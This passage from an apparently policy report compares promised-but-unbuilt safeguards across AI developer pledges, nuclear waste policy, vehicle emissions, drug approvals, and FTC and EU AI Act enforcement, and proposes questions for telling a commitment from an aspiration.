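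California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that has written only that it "may consider" pausing can continue without breaking its commitment.

California's law also leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A developer that changes its framework significantly has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. Anthropic could have removed its pause pledge under this law too, because companies can rewrite the promises that the law's fine enforces. The EU's approach is stricter because its code sets criteria that a framework has to meet, although developers still choose many of their own thresholds.

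South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, also moved from pledges to law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets baseline duties on safety, transparency and user protection, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

In 2026 developers began asking for limits that would bind their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals would take effect only if several companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. The institute also found that some companies'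 lobbying on legislation did not match their leaders' public statements.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry must slow its progress on the most advanced capabilities. He also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems. The same month, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Both pledges were new and voluntary, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the behaviour Microsoft's requires.

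OpenAI had earlier called for global institutions that could slow AI development when needed, according to the Future of Life Institute. If such an institution had legal powers, a developer could no longer avoid a pause by revising its own framework.

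## How courts and agencies treat safeguards that do not exist yet

Since the 1970s, American courts and agencies have had to decide how much weight to give safeguards that do not exist yet. Nuclear regulators licensed reactors because they expected that a disposal site for the waste would be found. Air pollution law lets the government require equipment that few plants have installed, and it once set limits that no car on sale could meet. Drug regulators let companies sell some medicines before trials have confirmed that patients benefit. These fields differ greatly in who must prove what, and in who bears the consequences if the safeguard never arrives.

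### Nuclear waste: confidence in a repository

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years. Most early American plants had only small storage pools because their designers expected the fuel to cool for a while and then go elsewhere for reprocessing or disposal, but by the late 1970s the plants had nowhere to send it.

In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had established that nuclear waste could be disposed of safely. The NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) recounts that the agency refused, but said it "would not continue to license reactors" without "reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal. This is unusually clear evidence of reliance, since the agency itself made confidence in a future safeguard a condition of licensing. But the NRC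 had not held a hearing to test whether its confidence was justified.

Two plants were already running out of room. Vermont Yankee, whose pool held 600 fuel assemblies, would have had to close in August 1978. Its owner asked to fit 2,000 into the same pool by packing them more tightly. The owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota asked to go from 198 to 687. NRC staff checked that the new racks were safe, but did not consider what would happen if the fuel never left. When opponents objected, an NRC appeal board treated the 1977 statement as settling the matter.

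In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, sent the question back to the NRC. The agency had to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" of an off-site solution for the spent fuel by 2007–09, when the two plants' licences expired, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The court let the NRC answer for all reactors at once, without the cross-examination that opponents wanted. It also left the plants' permissions in force because suspending them would effectively have shut the plants down.

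The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) then asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to halt licensing, but the commission's chairman (1979) replied that the ruling did not require this. In the proceeding that followed, the NRDC complained that there was no standard for judging the promised safeguard, the government's disposal programme.

The NRC published its first "waste confidence" decision in 1984 and revised it as the dates slipped:

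| Year | When a repository would be available | Safe storage after a reactor's licence ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 1999 | No change | No change |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | Three scenarios: within 60 years of the licence ending, within 160 years, or never | Effects analysed for each scenario |

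The 1984 forecast used the same dates as the court's question, which were later than the 1998 deadline Congress had set for the government to start taking the fuel. These decisions applied to every reactor, so opponents of a particular plant could not reopen the question when the plant sought a licence.

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a nuclear waste repository. The Department of Energy applied to build one there in 2008, but withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of president. That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced its predicted date for a repository with "when necessary", so a missed deadline could no longer prove the forecast wrong.

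### The 2012 judgment and the replacement rule

New York and other states sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the decision in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The judges doubted that anyone could overcome the political obstacles to a repository, but they did not rule on that. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency must consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, unless the chance is so small as to be "remote and speculative". Reasonable assurance that a repository would open did not make the chance of failure negligible. If the NRC had been 90 per cent confident, for example, it would still have had to examine the consequences of the 10 per cent chance of failure. The court observed that the agency apparently had no long-term plan "other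 than hoping for a geologic repository".

The NRC had also argued that leaks from storage pools would do no significant harm, partly because it was adopting improvements that a task force had recommended. Judges normally give great weight to the NRC's technical judgement, but the court said it could not defer to the agency's view that these improvements would work because they were "thus far untested". The NRC had pointed to its inspections too. The court said this amounted to arguing that leaks would not happen because the agency was "on duty".

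The judgment led the NRC to stop issuing final licences that depended on the decision in August 2012, though it kept reviewing applications. It ended the suspension two years later (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage*, 2014). The new rule rests on an environmental study that includes a scenario in which no repository ever opens. The study found that, even then, most effects of keeping fuel at reactors would be small. It assumed that somebody would replace the storage casks about every hundred years and that regulators would keep supervising them. The rule took effect on 20 October 2014, and the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania received a 20-year licence extension the next day (Dillon, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*, 2014).

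States and environmental groups sued again and lost. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the NRC could make predictions from incomplete data. The agency had conceded that a breakdown in supervision would be "catastrophic" but considered it a remote possibility, and the court found that assumption reasonable.

Under the 2016 ruling, the agency must persuade the court that it has properly considered the environmental effects. Once it has done so for reactors in general, anyone who argues that a particular plant is different must produce substantial evidence.

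The court made the NRC examine what would happen if no repository were built, but could not make anyone build one. In 1977 the agency had said it would not license reactors unless it was confident about waste disposal. Since 2014 it has been able to license them after studying the effects of never having a repository, though it still thinks one will most likely be available within 60 years of a reactor's licence ending. This is more honest than its earlier assurance that a repository would be available "when necessary", but it also relieved the NRC of pressure to reconsider licensing if the repository was delayed further.

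### A commitment that still failed

The government had made a much firmer promise to the companies that own the reactors. Under a 1982 law and a standard contract published the next year, the companies paid fees for disposal, and the Department of Energy was to begin collecting their fuel by 31 January 1998. The government broke this promise even though it met the strict standard for a commitment used here. It specified a service and a date, anyone could see whether the fuel had been collected, and the companies could sue for damages if it hadn't.

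By late 2024 the government had paid about $11.1 billion for the breach, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024). The Energy Communities Alliance's *Today's Highlights & What to Know This Week* reports that an official audit put the remaining liability at $38.6 billion on 30 September 2025. The damages come from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury account for claims against the government, so they do not reduce the department's budget. Taxpayers bear the cost, and the officials and legislators who could deliver a repository lose little by waiting.

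A lack of industry money does not explain the failure. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* shows that reactor operators had paid in $21.8 billion by September 2025. With investment income, the fund held $52.2 billion in 2024. Operators and state regulators sued because there was no disposal programme, and the courts ordered the department to stop charging the fee, which it did in 2014.

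*How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) describes a weaker promise that the department has made to the owners of new reactors. Under a contract it began using about 17 years ago, the department need not finish collecting the fuel until ten years after a reactor's last licence expires. For a reactor that opens in 2030, runs for 40 years and gets a 20-year extension, the deadline would be 2100. After its costly failure to keep the earlier promise, the department also limited what it would owe for breaking this one. The contract caps damages at $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and the department may owe nothing if it fails because Congress did not act. The department published the original contract for public comment, but not this version. Bowen and Ponangi acknowledge that the new contract makes sense as a way to limit the government's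 losses, but they argue that it gives the department almost no reason to act.

Almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel sit at American plants, and the date the NRC forecast in 1990 has passed. Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate site the law authorises, but it has no funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026 the Department of Energy resumed its search for a nuclear waste solution after 16 years (Camacho, 2026, *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution*). It invited states to host "innovation campuses" that could combine waste disposal with fuel production and other nuclear industries. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* says that Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed memorandums in July to "continue exploring" the idea. Choosing a new repository site would require a change in the law, according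 to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle*.

### Air pollution: "adequately demonstrated"

In air pollution law the roles are often reversed, with the regulator saying a safeguard is ready so that it can require it, and the industry saying it is not. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new factories and power stations. The limits must reflect the best system of reducing emissions that the agency finds has been "adequately demonstrated", taking costs into account.

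Cement makers challenged one of the first of these limits in *Portland Cement Association v Ruckelshaus* (1973). The D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could base a limit on technology not yet in routine use. It could look to "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future", as long as the projection was reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry. But the EPA had released the details of the tests behind its limit only after adopting it, so the companies could not criticise them in time. The court sent the limit back for the EPA to answer their criticisms, and upheld it two years later.

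The EPA must therefore justify its projection. It can use results from a few plants, from foreign plants or from similar industries, but it has to publish them and respond to objections. If it fails to justify the projection, the court strikes down the limit, and companies can keep building plants with older equipment.

In 2015 the EPA set a limit for new coal-fired power stations that assumed they would capture part of their carbon dioxide. The agency's main example was Boundary Dam in Canada, where a 110-megawatt coal unit had begun capturing carbon dioxide the year before. Opponents said that one small, subsidised unit did not demonstrate the technology for an industry. Under a 2005 law, the EPA cannot treat a technology as adequately demonstrated solely because plants with certain federal support use it.

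In 2024 the EPA went much further, setting limits based on 90 per cent capture by 2032 for existing coal plants planned to run beyond 2038 and for new gas plants that run most of the time. The agency argued that Boundary Dam and other projects had shown this rate was achievable. Its critics replied that Boundary Dam had not sustained that rate over its years of operation, and that the pipelines and storage sites did not exist on the necessary scale. No court had settled the dispute by June 2025, when the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to repeal the limits. It argued, among other things, that 90 per cent capture had not been adequately demonstrated.

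The EPA needed evidence that would hold up in court before it could require carbon capture equipment, but developers of "CCS-ready" plants had not needed to show that the equipment worked.

### Limits that no car could meet

Congress took a bolder approach to cars. The 1970 act required 1975 models to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Legislators set these limits knowing that no company had a compliant car ready for mass production, an approach called technology forcing. Companies that sold non-compliant cars faced penalties of up to $10,000 per car.

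The act's one exception let a company apply for a one-year delay if it showed that effective technology was not available, that it had made a good-faith effort, and that the delay was essential to the public interest or public health. This put the burden of proof on the industry, whereas the "adequately demonstrated" test puts it on the EPA.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and Ruckelshaus refused. Very few of their test cars had met the limits, and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The EPA concluded that it was available by adjusting the companies' results to predict how the cars would perform with changes such as better fuel and a replacement catalyst.

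In *International Harvester v Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sided with the companies. It held that they had met their burden of proof with tests of real cars, so the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable, and it had not. The judges also compared the harm from each possible mistake. Granting an unnecessary delay would mean somewhat more pollution for a year, while wrongly refusing one might stop much of the industry from selling cars. They wrote that the EPA's power to shut down the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because the industry supported so many jobs.

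Ruckelshaus granted the delay that April but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. To meet these limits, carmakers fitted most new American cars from the 1975 model year with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. The EPA also required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalyst.

Under the act, the technology arrived on time but the full reduction in emissions did not. After further delays, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure did not return until the 1990s. Still, the law probably greatly sped up the converter's introduction. Engineers had worked on catalysts since the 1950s, but carmakers had little commercial reason to install them. In 1969, carmakers had settled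 a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

### Medicines: sold while a trial is owed

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients before selling it. In 1992, partly in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a faster route for serious illnesses, called accelerated approval. A company can win this approval by showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It usually then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, or the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

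The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs is conditional on further trials, and unlike with most promised safeguards, there is a count of how many are overdue. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021. Trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The delays ranged from months to almost 12 years. The proportion, about a third, is not the overall rate of delay, because it leaves out trials that finished late before the count and includes trials that were not yet due.

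The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who received a placebo. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women was meant to show whether the drug also made babies healthier. Its results were published in 2019, eight years after the approval. They showed no significant benefit for the babies and almost no difference in births before 35 weeks, at 11.0 per cent with the drug and 11.5 per cent without it.

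FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug's approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal and kept selling the drug. It argued that the confirmatory trial had included too few American women at high risk, which was a reasonable scientific question. The FDA did not hold a public hearing until October 2022, when the advisers voted 14 to 1 for removal. The agency withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, twelve years after granting it and about three and a half years after the trial results. Patients went on receiving a drug with no confirmed benefit while the FDA considered the case.

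Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. By the time of approval, it must also set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every 180 days, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation of the law. The FDA also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approvals.

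The first of these powers would not have solved the problem with Makena, because the drug's trial started in 2009, before approval. Once doctors in the United States could prescribe Makena, recruiting there became harder, since a woman who joined the trial might get a placebo. The company recruited most participants abroad. Starting a trial early helps, but selling the product can still make the evidence harder to collect, so the quicker withdrawal procedure may matter more.

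The burden of proof shifts after approval. Before approval, the company must produce evidence on the substitute measure. Afterwards, it must still prove the real benefit, but the FDA has to begin any withdrawal. The company can usually keep selling the product until the withdrawal is complete, so it benefits from delay even when the evidence doesn't support the product.

### How far the comparison with software goes

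People come to depend on software as they do on these technologies. Courts hesitated to close two nuclear plants or stop car production, and an agency would face similar pressure over software that hospitals or police forces use every day. Substitute measures can also mislead in software, as Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech did.

A larger difference is that engineers could measure car exhaust in grams of pollutant per mile, which is partly why exhaust limits worked. Some software safeguards have a similar measure, such as a false match rate, but there is no agreed unit for "appropriate human judgment" or for the risk of losing control of an AI system. A law that demands new technology has little force if nobody can tell whether a company has complied.

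Test results go out of date faster for software than for drugs. Each dose of a drug contains the same active ingredient that patients took in the trial, but a developer can change a program overnight, and an operator can change its threshold. A regulator that relied on one successful trial would need to decide which changes required another.

Software can also be written to detect a test. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their pollution controls fully during official tests and reduce them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The limit was precise and carried a real penalty, but for years the laboratory test did not measure what the cars emitted in ordinary use.

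Software can be much easier to withdraw than a drug or a reactor. A company that runs a program on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, although the company may contest an order to do so. But once a developer has published an AI model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies.

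## How a regulator can tell a commitment from an aspiration

Most of the promises in this table come from the earlier sections on weapons, cars, platforms, policing and AI. The last row is the US government's contract to collect nuclear waste, the only promise here that outsiders could enforce in court.

| Promise | Specification | Date | Acceptance test | Who could cancel it | What shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
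| Ethical governor, 2009 | Rules for blocking attacks, no maximum error rate | None | None | Its developers and funders | A simulation |
| Cluster munition duds, 2008 | Under 1% | End of 2018 | Each armed service checks its own weapons | The Pentagon | Replacements for some weapons |
| Uber's backup drivers, 2016 | Someone at the wheel | Immediate | None | Uber | Drivers whom hardly anyone supervised |
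| Automatic braking, 2016 | Slow by 5 to 10 mph in set tests | 2022 and 2025 | Crash institute's test, yearly public figures | Each carmaker | Brakes on at least 95% of each company's vehicles |
| Facebook's hate speech detection, 2018 | "Some of" the nuances | 2023 to 2028 | None | Facebook | Better software, share of hate speech caught unknown |
| Scanning of encrypted messages, UK, 2023 | Accuracy standards, no maximum error rate | None | Accreditation, largely on developers' evidence | The government | No accredited tool by mid-November 2026 |
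| Automatic deletion of custody images, 2019 | None | "When this was possible" | None | The Home Office | Nothing |
| Fairer police face search, 2025 | No required error rate | 2026, then "from next year" | Independent laboratory test, passed | The Home Office | Not yet in use |
| OpenAI's safety compute, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | None | OpenAI | Reportedly far less |
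| OpenAI's Media Manager, 2024 | A tool for copyright owners | 2025 | None | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | When a model becomes dangerous enough | The company's own assessment | Anthropic | Some safeguards; the company dropped the pledge in 2026 |
| Nuclear waste collection, 1983 | Collect spent fuel | January 1998 | Whether the fuel has gone | Nobody alone | Nothing, but billions in damages |

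In 11 of the 12 cases, including the carmakers', the promiser could drop the promise without anyone else's agreement. But enforceability did not determine whether the carmakers or the Department of Energy kept their promises. The carmakers delivered even though they were free to withdraw, while the Department could not escape its contract and still hasn't collected the fuel.

The carmakers had an advantage because automatic braking was already on sale. Most of the others promised safeguards that nobody had yet made work where they were needed. The rest failed for more ordinary reasons. Uber had drivers but did not measure whether they were watching the road, and the Home Office has an algorithm that passed its laboratory test but no firm date for using it. These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so counting how many cases lack each feature cannot establish which missing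 feature does the most harm.

### Six questions

The table suggests six things to ask before a promised safeguard counts in favour of a decision:

1. Does it already work somewhere outside a laboratory?
2. Does the promise state a result that someone can measure?
3. Will anyone test it in the conditions in which people will use it?
4. Does a named person or office have the job of delivering it, and the budget?
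5. What is the date?
6. Who imposes the consequence if it fails to arrive, and can the promiser stop them?

The specification, test, date and consequence define a commitment. A working instance and a funded owner are evidence that the promiser can deliver. The nuclear waste contract showed that the ability to deliver is separate from whether a promise is a commitment. A promiser can game all six features.

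A working example matters because engineers can estimate how long it will take to install a device that exists, but nobody can predict when a new one will be invented. When there is no working example, the usual trick is to point to success at an easier task. Zuckerberg cited the detection of terrorist propaganda as evidence that software would come to recognise hate speech, and the American working paper cited guided bombs as evidence that weapons could spare civilians. The regulator should ask whether the example does the same job on equally difficult cases.

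A measurable specification lets people who disagree about a promise agree on whether the promiser kept it. But the promiser may choose what to count. In 2023 the Pentagon said that any cluster munitions it might send to Ukraine would be newer variants with dud rates below 2.35 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives dud rates of 2 to 14 per cent for the older American types. Both figures could be right, since the Pentagon was describing only the shells it had selected. A specification therefore has to state which items the percentage covers as well as the percentage itself.

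Tests in operating conditions expose a product to the mud, poor light and bored drivers that a laboratory leaves out. A developer can still tune the product to a known test, or run the test repeatedly and report the best result. A device with a 20 per cent chance of passing each run has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). The tester should register every run in advance, keep some of the test cases secret and test again after significant changes.

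An owner with a budget matters because a safeguard that belongs to a whole organisation has to compete for money every year with projects that have their own champions. Organisations can meet this requirement in name only by appointing an owner who doesn't control spending. A regulator can also ask whether the owner has the power to delay a launch.

A promise with no date can never be late. If the date is distant, the officials who made the promise may have retired before it falls due, so a ten-year promise needs milestones along the way. Whoever made the promise can also postpone the date in small steps, each of which looks too minor to challenge.

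The consequence of breaking a commitment can be too small to matter, or it can fall on the wrong people, as when taxpayers pay for the Department of Energy's breach. It can also be too severe to impose. The judges in the 1973 car emissions case thought this was true of the EPA's power to stop car production. A threat to stop a company from expanding is easier to carry out.

### Two promises with a number and a date

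The Pentagon's dud-rate policy and OpenAI's compute pledge look like commitments at first sight, because both had a percentage and a deadline.

| Feature | Dud rate, 2008 | OpenAI's compute, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Working instance | One air-dropped weapon said to comply, nothing for most artillery | The compute existed, but not the methods it was meant to produce |
| Measurable specification | Yes, though with no fixed mix of conditions | A share of a total that OpenAI did not publish |
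| Test in operating conditions | Planned, but not yet designed | None |
| Owner with a budget | Each service separately, with too little money | Two named leaders who did not control the compute |
| Date | End of 2018, with no milestones | July 2027, with no yearly minimum |
| Consequence held by others | None for American forces | None |

The dud-rate policy has an adequate date and a nearly adequate specification, but its acceptance test is weaker. In the 2008 cable, the US State Department told its diplomats that each service would have to "establish a mechanism" for checking its own dud rates and take "remedial action" if they were too high, so the test was itself a promised safeguard. More than a decade later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon still needed to determine whether such reliability was achievable in both laboratory and real-world conditions.

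The budget did not show a firm commitment either. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the Army's replacement programme for artillery submunitions received $58 million in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, partly to inform "the Army's cluster munition replacement strategy". The Army was therefore still working on its strategy after the deadline had passed.

The policy was stricter with foreign countries than with the Pentagon, which had made its promise only to itself. Any country that received non-compliant cluster munitions from the United States after Gates signed the policy had to promise the US government not to use them after 2018.

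A legislator who read the cable in 2008 could have seen most of the signs that the policy was an aspiration. The underfunding came later, but a legislator could have asked which budget would fund the policy. To make the policy a commitment, Congress would have needed to put the limit in a statute, appoint an outside tester and set an earlier deadline, perhaps 2013, for the first compliant artillery shell.

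OpenAI's pledge fails on more counts. The company promised processors for research, which might not have produced a safeguard even if OpenAI had supplied every one. The deadline was also loose. OpenAI could meet it by supplying everything in the fourth year, so an auditor at the end of the third would find no breach even if the company had supplied nothing.

OpenAI could easily have made its pledge checkable by publishing the amount of compute it had promised, setting a minimum for each year, and letting an auditor check the records. Attaching a consequence to a broken pledge would have been harder, because no outsider had a right to the compute. A government that wanted to rely on the pledge could have made it a condition of a contract or permit.

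### Tools that supply what is missing

NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was mature enough for a space mission. The scale now has nine steps, which other agencies have adapted:

| Level | What the developer has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles |
| 2 | A concept for using them |
| 3 | Analysis or experiments that support the concept |
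| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components that work in a realistic environment |
| 6 | A prototype that works in a realistic environment |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | A system that has worked in ordinary service |

Arkin's simulated governor was at about level 3 or 4, while automatic braking was at level 9 when the carmakers made their pledge. The US Government Accountability Office has long recommended that weapons programmes wait for level 7 before starting full development. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same level before giving an unbuilt safeguard much weight.

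A level applies only to a particular use. Automatic braking can be at level 9 for slow traffic in daylight but well below that for pedestrians on a dark road. The scale measures maturity rather than performance. Facebook's hate speech classifiers were in ordinary service, and so at level 9, when the company's own staff estimated that they removed only a few per cent of hate speech.

Safety cases deal with performance more directly. Each is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case for its test cars, Uber might have argued that a car would not hit a pedestrian because the driver would be watching the road, would notice the danger and would have time to brake. Supporting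 the first step would have required Uber to produce its camera footage and someone to review it.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Regulators need someone whose job is to look for flaws in the safety case's argument.

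Staged permits limit how many people a mistake can hurt. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a person at the wheel, testing them without a driver, and offering them to the public. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Arizona had no permit to suspend in 2018, so its governor had to intervene himself.

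Small stages reveal common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. By the same arithmetic as in the dud-rate test, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 60 years to cover that distance. Regulators must therefore judge early stages on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, and accept some doubt about whether these predict deaths.

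Expiry clauses change who benefits from delay. The maker of Makena could keep selling its drug while the FDA worked towards withdrawing it, whereas Zoox's permission ends in 2028 unless the government acts. Routine renewal weakens these clauses. EU legislators had already extended the temporary exemption for scanning unencrypted messages once, from August 2024 to April 2026, because the permanent law was not ready. An expiry clause works better if renewal requires new evidence. Permissions without an expiry clause can last by default. Shanahan's 2017 memo had no end date, and as of July 2023 the Biden administration had not indicated whether it would review the memo, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

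A financial bond is money that the promiser hands over in advance and loses if it does not deliver the safeguard. American coal companies must post one before they mine, to cover the cost of restoring the land. A bond will change a company's behaviour only if its value, multiplied by the chance of detecting a failure, exceeds what the company saves by not delivering. If a safeguard costs $50 million and a test would detect its absence 80 per cent of the time, the bond must be more than $62.5 million. Some states weakened the system by letting large coal companies rely on their own financial health instead of providing cash or insurance. When several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, much of their restoration work had no outside funding.

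Independent testing supplies the measurement that several of these tools need, but publication has to be independent too. The National Physical Laboratory measured the bias in British police software well, but the Home Office decided when to publish the results.

### What deception law can reach

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include making a claim about a product without a reasonable basis. In *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), the FTC tells companies that if they call a tool accurate and free of bias, they need proof "at the time you make the claim", so testing it later is not enough. This rule matters for promised safeguards because it forbids companies from selling a product on results they only expect to achieve as if they had already achieved them.

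The guidance came from the FTC's case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also undermined the company's claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

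In December 2024, all five FTC commissioners voted for a settlement that allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The order became final the next month and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. The company cannot cancel the testing requirement or the penalty, but they apply only to what it says about its software and do not require it to make the software fair.

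The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further because it concerned what the company did. From 2012 to 2020, it used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or expelled customers whom the software had wrongly matched. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC’s Rite Aid settlement* explains that the FTC treated this use of the technology as an unfair practice, a charge that does not depend on a false claim.

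Rite Aid's first supplier had expressly disclaimed any warranty that the software was accurate or reliable, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked whether anyone had tested it. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single photograph, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. No one could have been in all those places, so even a basic check of the alerts would have exposed the problem.

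Under the settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. After that, it needs proof of accuracy before deploying any similar system, and must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. The chief executive must certify compliance every year, according to the FTC. These terms include most of the features covered by the six questions, but they came more than a decade after the first shops installed the software.

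Deception law is harder to apply to forecasts. The FTC can challenge a prediction that a company has no reasonable basis for making, but a hope that software will be better in five to ten years is very hard to disprove. A forecast given to a Senate committee is also not an advertisement. The law may even encourage vaguer promises, because a company needs proof to claim "zero bias" but claims almost nothing by saying it is "working towards fairness".

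The regulator can also cancel the consequence, so even a consequence outside the promiser's control is only as durable as the independence of the body that controls it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service that probably helped users write false or misleading product reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The agency found that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened innovation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports. The FTC was acting on an instruction in President Trump's AI plan to review its past orders, though its decision may have been right on the merits. Congress can intervene too. It curbed the FTC's powers after a 1978 proposal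 to limit advertisements for sugary food on children's television, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

### The EU's unfinished standards

Regulators also make promises. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, and most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act describes the duties, which include accuracy and robustness, in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty, so the standards are in effect the test of compliance.

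In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

EU legislators responded by postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited late standards and the late creation of national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied.

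The EU had a good case for waiting for the standards, because without them 27 countries might have interpreted the same words differently and small companies would have struggled to know what to do. But the standards were never compulsory, and the duties could have applied without them. The EU could have started with lenient enforcement or with the duties that need little technical detail, such as keeping records.

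The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling that model to private customers without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that first reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore be exempt.

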